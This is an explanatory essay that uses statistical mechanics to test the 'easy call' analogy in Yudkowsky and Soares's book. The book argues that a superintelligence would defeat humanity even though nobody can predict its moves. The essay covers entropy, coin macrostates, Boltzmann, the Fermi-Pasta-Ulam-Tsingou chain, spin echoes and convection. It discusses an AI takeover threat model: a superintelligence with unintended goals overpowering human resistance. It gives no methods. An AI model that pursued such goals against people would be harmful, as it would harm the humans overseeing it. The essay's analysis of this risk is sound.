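# Statistical-mechanics macrostates as an analogy for predicting contests between agents

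## The claim and the physics terms it borrows

Statistical mechanics is the physics that explains how matter behaves in bulk, such as how it melts, mixes and cools, from the motion of its molecules. A physicist can be sure that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where any one molecule will go. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence use this as an analogy for contests between unequal opponents. They argue that someone could know a much stronger agent will win without being able to predict any of its moves.

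Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduce the analogy in the opening pages of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Lincoln Quirk quotes the passage in his review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. If you buy a lottery ticket tomorrow, nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up, but they can still make "a very strong prediction" that you will lose. If you drop an ice cube into hot water, nobody can work out where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but it is "near-certain" that the cube will melt. Yudkowsky and Soares add that half of physics is like this, because we can't calculate the exact path but "we know where almost all paths lead."

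They call forecasts of this sort "easy calls" and the rest "hard calls", and they think good forecasting is largely a matter of telling the two apart. Dates are hard calls. *Book Review*, a mostly approving account of the book, quotes them as saying that one can often foresee that somebody will eventually build what physics permits, but that predicting exactly when has proved much harder. According to Steven Adler's review, which shares the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also decline to predict whether superintelligence will need some new method beyond today's language models and what steps it would take to outwit people.

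Chapter 6 of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, "We'd Lose", covers the contest itself. They define superintelligence as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They write that predicting such an AI could defeat humanity "looks to us like a very easy call", while predicting its angle of attack is a hard one. The publisher's description of the book says more bluntly that the contest "wouldn't even be close".

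This is a narrower claim than the one in the title. Adler finds three claims under the title: that a superintelligence built with today's techniques will have goals nobody intended, that humans will be in the way of those goals, and that it will be capable enough to get what it wants over human resistance. An analogy about who wins bears only on the third. Quirk makes a similar distinction, agreeing that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but finding it less persuasive that it would choose to. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, apply the label "easy call" to the whole chain of claims as well as to the contest, so a reader who accepts the ice cube analogy can end up accepting more than it supports.

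### Two readings of the ice cube

Taken modestly, the passage makes a point about logic: unpredictable details do not make an outcome unpredictable. This is true, and plenty of cases besides ice bear it out. Take a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. No one can foresee the second in which it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is one half multiplied by itself sixty times, about one in a billion billion. Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until they swamp any forecast, can behave the same way. *The Power of Intelligence* makes the point for relatively simple ones: particular events are out of reach, and one can still predict their statistics reliably. (The same essay argues that chaos puts a ceiling on what intelligence can achieve, since a planner who cannot predict cannot plan. Unpredictability gets in the stronger agent's way too.)

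The modest reading rebuts only the objection that if you can't say how an agent would win, you can't know that it would. Many outcomes are just as unpredictable as the details leading up to them. The weather ten days from now, for example, is no easier to forecast than the weather three days from now, and the example of ice cubes gives no reason to think otherwise. Anyone who claims that a particular outcome is predictable still has to explain why.

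The strong reading is that the forecast deserves the confidence people give to a physical law. Quirk calls the passage a great starting point but objects that the physics example insinuates a "natural law" degree of confidence, more than the authors probably have, and he finds the effect smug.

Yudkowsky compared lotteries with thermodynamics long before the book, in his 2008 essay *Perpetual Motion Beliefs*, which criticizes people who treat a small probability as permission to hope. A smashed egg has some minute chance of reassembling itself and leaping back into your hand, so the rule against it is only probabilistic. He insists that you must still expect the egg to stay smashed, because the laws of probability are theorems. He says a lottery player who protests "you can't prove I won't win" makes the same mistake as someone waiting for the egg to reassemble. He is right, but his argument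 is about taking a probability seriously once you have one, and it doesn't establish how large the probability is. When a reader asked about cases where the odds are less lopsided, a reply beneath the essay said they are less lopsided for lottery tickets than for thermodynamics, and less still for roulette wheels, but that the same principles apply to all three.

Yudkowsky's stated confidence that AI will kill him is far lower than the confidence physics gives that the ice cube will melt. He told a New York Times reporter that the chance was 99.5 percent, according to an article reposted on Currier's blog, which leaves one chance in 200 that it won't happen. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, a ticket has one chance in 13,983,816 of winning the jackpot, and the ice cube's survival is vastly less likely than that. Yudkowsky's figure was given in conversation and is not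 a careful forecast. It also covers whether anyone builds such an AI at all, so his confidence about the contest alone may well be higher.

The book's use of "easy call" supports the same conclusion. Quirk searched for the phrase and found that it covers the predictions that your lottery ticket will lose and that Stockfish, a chess program, will beat you. It also covers a forecast someone could have made in 1975, that future chess programs would not throw away their queens, and the prediction that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose airliner broke up in the air in 1972, would die. She survived, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite her in their last chapter as a ray of hope because her case shows that an easy call can fail. "Easy call" therefore cannot mean "as sure as the second law of thermodynamics". The predictions also rest on different kinds of reasons, since the lottery forecast comes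 from counting tickets and the Stockfish forecast comes from a long record of people losing to chess programs.

The book's thesis, by contrast, is unqualified: if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth "will die". *Book Review* would put a "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees. Two pages later, the authors write more carefully that it seems to them the fate of everyone after superintelligence "can, with enough background knowledge and careful reasoning, be an easy call". That wording commits them to high confidence based on argument, and an argument, unlike the melting of ice, can contain mistakes. Quirk's complaint is fair as a complaint about tone, but it overstates what the authors claim about easy calls.

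Their practical case does not need the strong reading. Adler says that most readers can't be expected to match the authors' certainty, and that even a one or two percent chance of everyone dying would be an outlandish risk to tolerate. Quirk doesn't much care whether the number is 10, 50 or 90 percent. The reading does matter for deciding whether physics supports the forecast at all or only illustrates it, and that requires explaining the physics.

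### Ten coins

Toss ten fair coins in a row and write down what each one shows. There are 2 multiplied by itself ten times, or 1,024, possible sequences, all equally likely. One full sequence is a *microstate*, a complete description of the system. (For a glass of water, it would give the position and velocity of every molecule.) A *macrostate* is a coarse description that many microstates satisfy, such as "five heads", or "melted", or "White has won". Macrostates differ enormously in size, even with ten coins:

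| Heads | Sequences | Chance | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.0% | 3.3 |
| 8 | 45 | 4.4% | 5.5 |
| 7 | 120 | 11.7% | 6.9 |
| 6 | 210 | 20.5% | 7.7 |
| 5 | 252 | 24.6% | 8.0 |

The counts for fewer than five heads mirror those for more than five. The last column gives the *entropy* of each macrostate, the logarithm of its number of microstates. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit means twice as many microstates.

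Information theorists also use "entropy" for the average uncertainty about which state holds. For states with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p. If someone knows only that there are five heads, the 252 possible sequences are equally likely for her, and the formula gives log₂ 252, or 7.98 bits, the same number as in the table. If she then looks at the coins, her uncertainty drops to zero, although "five heads" still covers 252 sequences. Physics texts and AI essays switch between these two meanings often enough that it is worth checking which one is meant.

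The table also gives an exact sense to the paper's phrase "almost all paths". Physicists call a property *typical* when almost all microstates have it under a stated measure, which is a rule for how much weight each microstate gets. For fair coins, the obvious rule gives every sequence equal weight. There is no agreed rule for the possible courses of a war between people and machines, and without one "almost all" has no definite meaning.

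If the ten coins start heads up and a blindfolded person picks one at random every second and tosses it, imitating the jostling of molecules, the coins soon leave ten heads and hover around five, because most sequences have close to five heads. This illustrates the *second law* of thermodynamics: the entropy of an isolated system almost never falls noticeably. Ten coins follow the law only loosely, since on average they show ten heads for one second in every 1,024, or about one second every seventeen minutes. A hundred coins show all heads for one second in roughly 4 × 10²² years, about three trillion times the age of the universe. The rule for moving the coins is the same in both cases, but the larger number of coins turns a loose tendency into something reliable enough to call a law. A glass of water has far more than a hundred molecules, so a noticeable fall in its entropy is even less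 likely.

*Equilibrium* is the macrostate with the most microstates, given the energy and whatever else stays fixed. For the ten coins it is five heads. If three of the coins are glued heads up, the largest macrostates are instead six heads and seven heads, with 35 sequences each. Adler borrows the word to explain easy calls, which he says are about "the equilibrium that a system will settle into regardless of its specific path". His examples are the ice cube and a lost game against Stockfish. Ice water settles into an equilibrium in the physicist's sense, but a chess game ends at checkmate because the rules stop it there, and nobody predicts the winner by showing that won positions outnumber lost ones.

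Whether counting states gives the right prediction also depends on how the system moves between them. A system is *ergodic* if its average over a long time equals its average over all accessible states. The blindfolded tosser's coins are ergodic, so over a long afternoon they spend about 24.6 percent of the time at five heads, as the table predicts. If he instead picked two coins every second and turned both over, the number of heads could only stay the same or change by two. Starting from ten, it would always be even, so five heads, the largest macrostate, would never occur. A forecaster who averaged over all 1,024 sequences would get the wrong answer despite counting them correctly, because the coins would never reach half of those sequences.

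### Someone who wants heads

Suppose the coins are again tossed one at a time, but a second person, with her eyes open, turns over every tail as soon as it appears. An observer will now see ten heads nearly all the time, although that result is tied with ten tails as the rarest in the table. The second person is an *optimizer*, a process that brings about outcomes ranked high in some ordering (here, more heads is better) despite disturbances. A machine that did the same job would also qualify, because the definition doesn't require a mind.

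The modest reading of the ice cube also fits the player who turns the coins to heads. No one knows which coin the tosser will pick next, or which coin she will have to turn over, but everyone knows the table will show ten heads. Counting sequences no longer explains the forecast, since it gives odds of 1,023 to 1 against ten heads. The forecast is good because she can see the coins, is quick enough, and wants heads. If she couldn't see them, were too slow, or had no preference, the number of heads would go back to varying around five.

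Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this kind of reason when they turn from ice to AI. On the book's website, answering the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they write that as such systems get smarter, it becomes harder to predict exactly what they will do and easier to predict that they will reach whatever they were steering toward. Nothing in the melting of ice corresponds to that. The ice-cube forecast works because nothing in the glass is steering toward an outcome. The lottery forecast also depends on nobody steering the draw, since a buyer who had rigged it would win however many losing combinations there were.

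Suppose, finally, that a third person starts turning heads back into tails. The result then depends on which of the two is faster, who can see more of the table, and whether one of them thinks of holding the other's wrist. The 1,024 sequences still exist in the same proportions, but counting them doesn't help predict the winner. One of the two may be so much better that the result is not in doubt, but then we have to show that she is that much better than this opponent. For melting ice, chess programs and armies too, we need to ask what makes the outcome predictable, and whether it would still do so if part of the system opposed that outcome.

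## Melting ice: predicting an end state by counting

Put ten grams of ice, already at its melting point of 273 K (0 °C), into so much hot water that the water stays at 350 K (77 °C) throughout. Melting the ice takes about 3,340 joules of heat, all of which comes out of the water. When heat enters or leaves something at a steady temperature, its entropy changes by the heat divided by the temperature:

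- The ice gains 3,340 ÷ 273 = 12.23 joules per kelvin (J/K).
- The hot water loses 3,340 ÷ 350 = 9.54 J/K.
- Together they gain 2.69 J/K.

Total entropy rises because a given amount of heat changes the entropy of a cold object more than that of a hot one.

Entropy in joules per kelvin is the logarithm of a number of microstates, multiplied by a unit conversion factor. The formula is S = k ln W, where S is the entropy, W is the number of microstates, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K. Dividing 2.69 J/K by k gives 1.9 × 10²³, so there are about e^(1.9 × 10²³) times as many microstates with the ice melted as with it frozen. Written out, that number is a 1 followed by about 8 × 10²² zeros.

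The number is so large because there are so many molecules. Ten grams of ice contain 3.3 × 10²³ of them, and the number of microstates rises by a factor of only about 1.8 for each one. Multiplying 1.8 by itself that many times gives e^(1.9 × 10²³). A heater and a thermometer are enough to measure this figure, so nobody has to list the microstates.

### Gas in one half of a box

The arrangements of a gas are easier to count directly. If each molecule in a box is equally likely to be in the left or right half, independently of the others, the chance that all N molecules are on the left is 2⁻ᴺ. For 100 molecules it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance of a fair coin landing heads 100 times in a row.

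| Molecules | Chance that all are in the left half | Typical departure from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 32% |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 10% |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ | 1% |
| 10²⁰ | about 10^(−3 × 10¹⁹) | 0.00000001% |

The last column is the standard deviation of the number of molecules on the left, as a share of the average number there. Each molecule contributes a variance of 1/4, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so N molecules have a variance of N/4 and a standard deviation of √N/2. Dividing this by the average number on the left, N/2, gives 1/√N. With 10²⁰ molecules, roughly a teaspoonful of air, the number on the left typically differs from its average by five billion, which is far too small a share of the total for anyone to notice. An imbalance of one part in a million would be ten thousand standard deviations from the average, with a probability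 of about one in 10 to the power of 22 million.

This depends on the molecules moving independently. If a hundred molecules stuck together in ten clumps of ten, the chance of finding them all on the left would rise back to one in 1,024, and the typical departure to 32 percent. A large number of parts does not make a system predictable if the parts move together. A war involves millions of people, but its outcome may depend on a handful of independent events.

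### Boltzmann's account

The table shows only that lopsided arrangements are rare, not that a gas released from the left half will spread out. In the late nineteenth century, the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained why the gas spreads out, and Sheldon Goldstein defends that explanation as basically correct in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*.

It takes 6N numbers to give the positions and velocities of N molecules, so physicists treat a microstate as a point in a space of 6N dimensions, called phase space. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so "counting" microstates here means measuring the volume they fill. As the molecules move, the point moves through phase space. There are vastly more equilibrium microstates than non-equilibrium ones. For 10²⁰ particles, the non-equilibrium microstates together fill a share of the volume of order 10^(−10²⁰). Goldstein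 stresses that the motion favours no particular equilibrium microstate over any other microstate. From this difference in volume, he concludes that the motion would have to be "ridiculously special" to keep the gas out of equilibrium for long, unless the starting microstate was just as special.

Liouville's theorem, a result in mechanics, explains why these sizes matter. If you follow every microstate in a region of phase space for an hour, the region they end up in has exactly the same volume, even if its shape is very different. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) applies this to a macrostate that is not yet in equilibrium, such as a glass of water with a half-melted ice cube. All the macrostates with lower entropy are usually far smaller, even combined, than this one, so only a tiny minority of its microstates can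 have moved into them an hour later.

### Loschmidt's objection

Josef Loschmidt, a contemporary of Boltzmann's, objected that the laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse. If the velocity of every molecule were reversed after the ice melted, the molecules would retrace their paths, the cube would form again, and the heat would go back into the water. Just after the reversal, the glass would look like any other glass of water with no ice in it, and everything that followed would obey the laws of motion, so those laws alone can't rule out unmelting. Lord Kelvin had described the same kind of reversal in 1874, imagining boulders rising out of the mud to rejoin the mountains they had fallen from.

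Boltzmann replied that such microstates exist but are extremely rare. For the gas, Liouville's theorem gives their fraction of the total. If every microstate with all the molecules on the left runs for a minute and then has its velocities reversed, the result is the set of microstates whose molecules will all be on the left exactly one minute later. Neither the motion nor the reversal changes the set's phase-space volume, so it is still 2⁻ᴺ of the total, or 8 × 10⁻³¹ for 100 molecules.

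Today's defenders of Boltzmann express this by calling thermodynamic behaviour typical, meaning that almost all microstates in a macrostate, measured by volume, produce it. Joel Lebowitz (1999), in *Statistical Mechanics*, recalls that Boltzmann put a remark by the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs on the cover of one of his books. It said that the impossibility of an uncompensated fall in entropy seems to be reduced to "an improbability". Ernst Zermelo, another critic, pointed out that an isolated gas must eventually return almost to where it started. Boltzmann compared him to a gambler who calculates that a thousand ones in a row are possible and decides that his dice are loaded because he hasn't seen it happen. Goldstein estimates that the gas's return would take of order 10^(10²⁰), a number so large that the choice of time unit makes no practical difference.

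Goldstein adds that typicality concerns only whether a set of exceptions is small enough to ignore, so the difference between a probability of a half and one of three quarters is irrelevant. He also says that our confidence that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine rests less on the long record of failures than on Boltzmann's explanation of why one can't work.

Boltzmann's argument works equally well backwards in time, which creates a problem. Almost all the microstates that look like a half-melted ice cube in hot water will lead to a more melted cube, and almost all of them also came from one. A forecaster who only counted microstates would correctly predict that the cube will melt further over the next ten minutes, but would wrongly infer that it was more melted ten minutes ago. Goldstein and colleagues deal with this by adding the "past hypothesis", which states that the universe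 began in a microstate typical of a very low-entropy macrostate. For the ice cube, the relevant part of the past is that someone took it out of a freezer.

### What counting takes for granted

A forecaster also needs a rule for weighting microstates. With the ten coins, giving equal weight to every number of heads, rather than to every sequence, would raise the chance of ten heads from one in 1,024 to one in eleven. Both calculations are correct, so arithmetic can't determine which weighting to use. Goldstein asks for a measure that people could have agreed on before considering the phenomenon, and that doesn't change as the system evolves. Phase-space volume meets the second condition because of Liouville's theorem. In *Probability as typicality*, Sérgio Volchan still asks how anyone justifies one particular choice, and Lebowitz concedes that no mathematical theorem can justify applying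 these probabilities to the world. Boltzmann's defense was that insurance companies manage without such a proof. But insurers can check their probabilities against records of past claims, and physicists can check theirs against measurements of heat.

The choice of macrostates also matters. Any exact arrangement of molecules in a glass of lukewarm water is as improbable as any other, so anyone who defined the observed arrangement as its own macrostate after seeing it could call the result a miracle. Even sensible choices give different entropies. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, E. T. Jaynes (1965) gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt. An experimenter who works with its temperature and pressure finds a different entropy from one who works with its strain and electric polarization. Jaynes concludes that asking for the crystal's entropy is meaningless until someone specifies which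 quantities describe its state.

The choice of macrostates can also affect how fast entropy appears to rise. In *Entropy growth during free expansion of an ideal gas* (2021), Chakraborti, Dhar and colleagues studied a gas of particles that never collide, released into a larger space. They defined macrostates by sorting the particles into cells of position and velocity. Entropy rose more slowly with narrower velocity cells, and not at all in the limit of infinitely narrow ones. According to *Boltzmann's entropy during free expansion of an interacting ideal gas* (2022), the growth should stop depending on the cells when particles collide. This matters little for ice, since any reasonable line between "melted" and "not melted" gives the same forecast.

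The most disputed assumption is that the system's motion will take it to equilibrium. Roman Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the Approach to Equilibrium in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*, objects to inferring "the system will reach equilibrium" directly from "almost all microstates are in equilibrium". A system in an exceptional microstate does not move to a typical one merely because there are more typical ones. His counterexample is a set of unconnected oscillators. They never exchange energy, so an oscillator that starts with most of the energy keeps it forever, however many other ways there are to share it.

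Liouville's theorem doesn't answer this objection. It shows that few microstates can move to lower entropy, but it allows them all to stay where they are, as the oscillators do. Frigg reports that Goldstein and his colleague Nino Zanghì told him they had never meant the short version, and that their claim also requires the laws of motion not to be special. Frigg finds the fuller claim promising, but his reconstruction of it needs three unproven conjectures about chaotic motion. In *Demystifying typicality* (2012), Frigg and Werndl try to fill the gap by arguing that gases are typically ergodic over nearly all of their accessible states. Chakraborti and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from their collisionless gas, which spreads out even though it is neither ergodic nor chaotic.

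Mathematicians had strictly proved surprisingly little by the time Goldstein and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019. Oscar Lanford's theorem of the 1970s shows that, for most starting microstates, a thin gas of billiard balls follows Boltzmann's equation and therefore his law of rising entropy. The proof covers only about a fifth of the average time between a ball's collisions. Physicists believed that the result held for far longer, but nobody had proved it. This gap doesn't cast doubt on the forecast that the ice will melt, because the forecast relies on the count together with the observation that heat passes from hot water into ice.

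### Reproducible results

The physicist Jaynes derived the second law differently, starting from what an experimenter can control. She can set the temperature and pressure of her sample but not the position of each molecule, so each repetition of the experiment starts from a different microstate within a region of volume W₀. The laws of motion carry this region to another of the same volume. To get the same macroscopic result every time, she needs the whole new region to fit inside the set of microstates compatible with that result, which has volume W′. It fits only if W′ is at least as large as W₀, so the final entropy can't be lower than the initial entropy. This is the second law, which Jaynes regards as a special case of a limit on every reproducible process.

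Suppose someone publishes a recipe for refreezing the ten grams of meltwater by sending its heat back into the water at 350 K. The recipe can specify temperatures and volumes but not the paths of molecules. The set of microstates it starts from is e^(1.9 × 10²³) times larger than the set it has to reach, so at most one attempt in e^(1.9 × 10²³) could succeed.

The argument rules out a reliable method of unmelting ice, but it doesn't establish that ice will melt. It would allow a cube to sit unchanged in hot water forever, because that result would be reproducible. Jaynes also requires the system to start in complete thermal equilibrium, because an experimenter can prepare a system that appears to be in equilibrium but still carries traces of its past. In a spin-echo experiment, for example, a sample's magnetization vanishes and then returns.

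Jaynes says W₀ measures both how much control the experimenter has over the microstate (its "objective" meaning) and how ignorant we are of it (its "subjective" meaning). Critics such as Goldstein and colleagues object to the subjective meaning. They ask whether heat flowed from hot things to cold ones before there were people, and whether it will still do so after we are extinct. They also describe a sealed room with a battery-powered heater that may be on or off. After ten minutes, the room either has warm air and a high entropy or is unchanged. An observer who gives each possibility a 50 percent chance calculates an entropy between the two, which is wrong in both cases.

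The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a related objection in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*. Someone who repeatedly measures a system and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability becomes, on average, less uncertain about its microstate. If entropy were her uncertainty, it would fall as she watched, and "watching a pot closely enough will keep it from boiling". Shalizi proposes defining entropy as the logarithm of the phase-space volume compatible with the macrostate, rather than as anyone's uncertainty.

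These objections don't refute the reproducibility argument, which depends only on the range of microstates a procedure produces, whatever anyone believes about them. In an online debate, *What are some critiques of Jaynes' approach to statistical mechanics?*, one of Jaynes's defenders complains that Shalizi overlooks this argument. The mathematician Arnold Neumaier makes a better criticism in the same debate. He objects that Jaynes has to be given the right macroscopic quantities at the start, when finding them is much of the work.

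Ice would melt just as surely in front of an observer who knew where every molecule was, provided she only watched. If she could also act on what she knew, she would be a different case, which physicists call Maxwell's demon. We rely on counting because we don't know what the individual molecules are doing, but our ignorance doesn't cause the melting. Similarly, nobody can foresee a stronger player's moves, but this plays no part in why that player wins.

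### The same water in a freezer

If the ten grams of meltwater, at 273 K, are put in a freezer at 255 K (−18 °C), they freeze. The water's entropy falls by the same 12.23 J/K that it gained in melting, and the number of microstates available to its molecules drops enormously. The water releases 3,340 joules into the colder surroundings, raising their entropy by 3,340 ÷ 255 = 13.10 J/K. Total entropy therefore rises by nearly 0.9 J/K, so microstates with the water frozen now outnumber those with it liquid by a factor of about e^(6 × 10²²).

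The molecules, the laws of motion and the method of counting are the same as before, but the change in the temperature of the surroundings reverses the forecast. At exactly 273 K the gain and the loss cancel, so counting favours neither ice nor water. The amount of hot water also matters. Five grams at 350 K can give up only about 1,600 joules before reaching the freezing point, which would melt about half of the cube.

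A freezer stays cold only because a motor pumps heat out of it into the kitchen. If the kitchen is at 293 K (20 °C), the second law requires the motor to use at least 500 joules of electricity to remove the heat from these ten grams. Goldstein traces the low-entropy states we find on Earth to a similar exchange. The Earth absorbs high-energy photons from the Sun and sends the energy back into space as many more low-energy photons. Together these have much more entropy than the photons absorbed, so entropy can fall on Earth while the total rises.

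If someone unplugs the freezer, the inside warms to the temperature of the kitchen and the ice melts. Counting gives the right answer whether or not the freezer is plugged in, but we can't use it to predict whether anyone will unplug it. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem in their example by specifying that the ice cube falls into hot water.

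## Systems that do not settle into their most numerous state

Ice in hot water ends up in the macrostate with the most microstates. Many other systems don't, even when no agent interferes. Sometimes another method still predicts the outcome correctly. In other cases nobody can predict it, which is a much more serious problem for anyone who claims to know how a contest will end.

### A chain that returns to its starting shape

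In the early 1950s, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam used an electronic computer at Los Alamos to study how a system approaches equilibrium. Mary Tsingou programmed the machine and ran the calculations, so physicists now call this the Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou (FPUT) problem. *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I* (Fermi, Pasta and Ulam, 1955) describes the system as a row of up to 64 equal masses joined by springs, with both ends fixed.

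If each spring pulls in exact proportion to its stretch, the chain vibrates in independent patterns called modes. In mode 1 the whole chain swings as a single arch, and in mode 2 it swings as two half-length arches moving in opposite directions. There are as many modes as masses. Each mode keeps the energy it starts with, so the chain never reaches equilibrium, and Frigg's unconnected oscillators don't for the same reason.

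Fermi and his colleagues therefore added a small extra force. In one version, the acceleration of mass i was

ẍᵢ = (xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ) + α[(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² − (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)²],

where xᵢ is the mass's displacement and α sets the strength of the extra term, which they kept to about a tenth of the ordinary force. The extra term lets energy pass between modes. They expected it to spread until every mode had an equal share on average, a condition called equipartition, and they wanted to measure how long that took.

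Equipartition has far more microstates than a state with nearly all the energy in one mode. For 32 masses, if we ignore the small amount of energy stored in the extra force, the microstates with at least 99 percent of the energy in mode 1 fill (1/100)³¹ of the available phase space, or one part in 10⁶².

The chain started at rest in the shape of mode 1. At first the energy spread to mode 2, then mode 3, as expected. Then it stopped spreading and moved back and forth among a few low modes. At one point mode 2 held more energy than all the others combined. Within about 30,000 computation steps, mode 1 was back to within one percent of its original energy. The total energy stayed constant throughout, which served as a check on the arithmetic.

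Some physicists still suspected numerical error or thought a longer run would show the energy spreading. *The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam problem*, by Berman and Izrailev, reports that James Tuck, a Los Alamos colleague, ran the chain for much longer in 1961. After about 80,000 swings of mode 1, more than 99 percent of the energy was back where it began. Tuck also tried Loschmidt's reversal on the computer, flipping every velocity after a few thousand cycles, and all the energy went back to the first mode. In a chaotic system, rounding errors would have grown until they prevented the energy from returning.

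Berman and Izrailev trace two explanations to the mid-1960s. Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal found that a closely related equation produces solitons, solitary waves that pass through each other and keep their shape, so the starting pattern can reassemble. Boris Chirikov found that the chain becomes chaotic when the strength of its motion exceeds a threshold, and that it then shares its energy much as Fermi had expected. The 1955 runs were below that threshold.

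As of 2023, no simulation had brought the original chain to equipartition, according to Reiss and Campbell (2023) in *The Metastable State of Fermi–Pasta–Ulam–Tsingou Models*. They compared the chain with the Toda lattice, which has a slightly different spring law and whose motion stays regular forever. The two behave almost identically for a long time before the FPUT chain starts to behave differently and spread its energy.

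Estimates of that time vary widely. *Intermittent many-body dynamics at equilibrium* (2016) extrapolates to about 10¹⁴ time units for the original energy, which would have taken about ten years to simulate on its authors' computer. *The two-stage dynamics in the Fermi-Pasta-Ulam problem* (2011) extrapolates to times of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ at low energies. *Resonant Interactions in the α-FPUT Lattice with Site-Dependent Coefficients* holds that such chains do reach equipartition, only very slowly. But the mathematician Bob Rink has proved that in a chain with fixed ends, almost all motions of sufficiently low energy keep approximately repeating themselves and never mix.

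These results can all be right, because the answer depends on whether one lowers the energy of a chain of fixed size or makes the chain longer and longer. For very long chains, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou problem after 70 years*, find that the time to equipartition is proportional to 1/g², where g measures how far the chain is from the nearest one that never mixes, so halving g quadruples the time. If the masses are so unequal that each mode occupies only a short stretch of the chain, the time grows faster as g shrinks, first as 1/g⁴ and then as 1/g⁶. Fu and colleagues consider it an open question whether short chains always reach equipartition.

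Counting gave Fermi and his colleagues the wrong forecast, but the chain was predictable. Anyone with the equations and a computer could predict the return of mode 1, and Berman and Izrailev report that a pencil-and-paper approximation gets its timing right to within 15 percent. Even when counting gives the right final state, it doesn't show how long the system will take to reach it. For example, a forecast that ice will melt in ten minutes depends on how fast heat moves through water.

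### Spins that come back into step

Loschmidt's reversal is impossible for the molecules in a glass of water, but in 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn managed something very like it with the protons in a liquid. A proton behaves like a tiny magnet, and in a magnetic field its direction, or spin, turns at a steady rate. Hahn started with the spins pointing the same way, so together they magnetized the sample. Because the field was slightly stronger in some places, some spins turned faster than others, and soon they pointed in every direction and the magnetization vanished. Hahn then applied a pulse that flipped all the spins at once. Once as much time had passed after the pulse as before it, the spins were aligned again and the magnetization returned, an effect called the spin echo.

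The spins realign because the pulse turns every lead into an equal lag. By time τ, a spin that turns at rate ω has gone through an angle ωτ. The pulse changes the angle to −ωτ, and by time 2τ the spin has turned through another ωτ, which brings it back to zero. The rate cancels out, so fast and slow spins return to zero together. Likewise, runners who set off together at different speeds and all turn round at a whistle get back to the starting line together.

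Lavis (2004), in *The Spin-Echo System Reconsidered*, simulated 500 spins with rotation rates chosen at random between 0.75 and 1.25 radians per unit of time. By time 100, the fastest could be eight turns ahead of the slowest, and the spins looked scrambled. He then applied the flip, and at time 200 the spins were aligned again.

Whether this breaks the second law depends on the choice of macrostates. If a physicist sorts spins only roughly by direction and rate, the entropy rises close to its maximum and then falls all the way back. John Blatt concluded in 1959 that the foundations of statistical mechanics should not rest on such rough sorting. Ridderbos and Redhead complained that the echo is "completely miraculous" under that description, and *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) surveys their argument. In *Consistent thermodynamics for spin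 echoes*, Anastopoulos and Savvidou (2010) choose macrostates that also record how each spin's direction is correlated with its molecule's position. The position determines the local field and therefore the rate of turning, so the sample stays ordered throughout, and by their definition the entropy never falls. *Information in statistical physics* compares an onlooker who sees only the magnetization to the audience of a conjuror who secretly preserves the order of the pack while shuffling.

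I would not need to settle that argument to forecast the echo, and neither did Hahn: he knew how he had prepared the sample.

 

Someone who knows only that the magnetization is zero cannot predict whether the pulse will restore it. In a second sample, collisions and interactions between spins might have scrambled the directions irreversibly. Both samples would have zero magnetization, but the pulse would restore it only in the first. The macrostate therefore leaves the outcome open, and counting the microstates within it does not help. Predicting the outcome requires knowing the sample's history. An enemy who sees only that cavalry has scattered has the same problem, because the riders may be feigning a retreat and ready to turn back at a signal.

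### Heated fluid

Chains and spins fail to reach equilibrium because of how they move, whereas a hot plate below and a cold plate above keep the fluid between them out of equilibrium. Left alone, the fluid would settle at one temperature throughout, its most numerous macrostate. While the plates are heated and cooled, heat keeps flowing through the fluid and total entropy keeps rising, with the increase occurring outside the fluid.

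If the temperature difference is small, the fluid stays still and conducts the heat. If the difference is large enough, the fluid starts to circulate in rolls, rising in some places and sinking in others. This is convection. Warm fluid at the bottom is lighter and tends to rise, but friction slows it and it loses heat to its surroundings on the way. Physicists compare these effects with the Rayleigh number,

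Ra = gβΔTd³ / νκ,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, β is how much the fluid expands per degree, ΔT is the temperature difference, d is the depth, ν is the viscosity and κ is the rate at which heat diffuses. Between two rigid plates that conduct heat well, rolls begin when Ra passes about 1,708. Five millimetres of water near room temperature gets there when the lower plate is about one degree warmer than the upper one. A layer twice as deep needs only an eighth of that difference.

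This forecast comes from working out whether a small disturbance will grow or die away, not from counting the fluid's microstates. It is reliable enough for engineers to use.

In a level, evenly heated tray, the equations favour neither clockwise nor anticlockwise rotation for a given roll, because the mirror image of any pattern of rolls is equally possible. A faint draught or vibration decides the direction. To predict it, a forecaster would have to measure those disturbances in advance, even if she had a better theory. She could also make the direction predictable by warming one side of the tray first.

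The same can happen in contests. If everyone wants to use the messaging service their friends use, it may be safe to predict that one service will dominate, even though small early accidents decide which one. Which service wins corresponds to the direction of the roll. In Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast, the equivalent of warming one side is a difference in ability large enough to outweigh such accidents.

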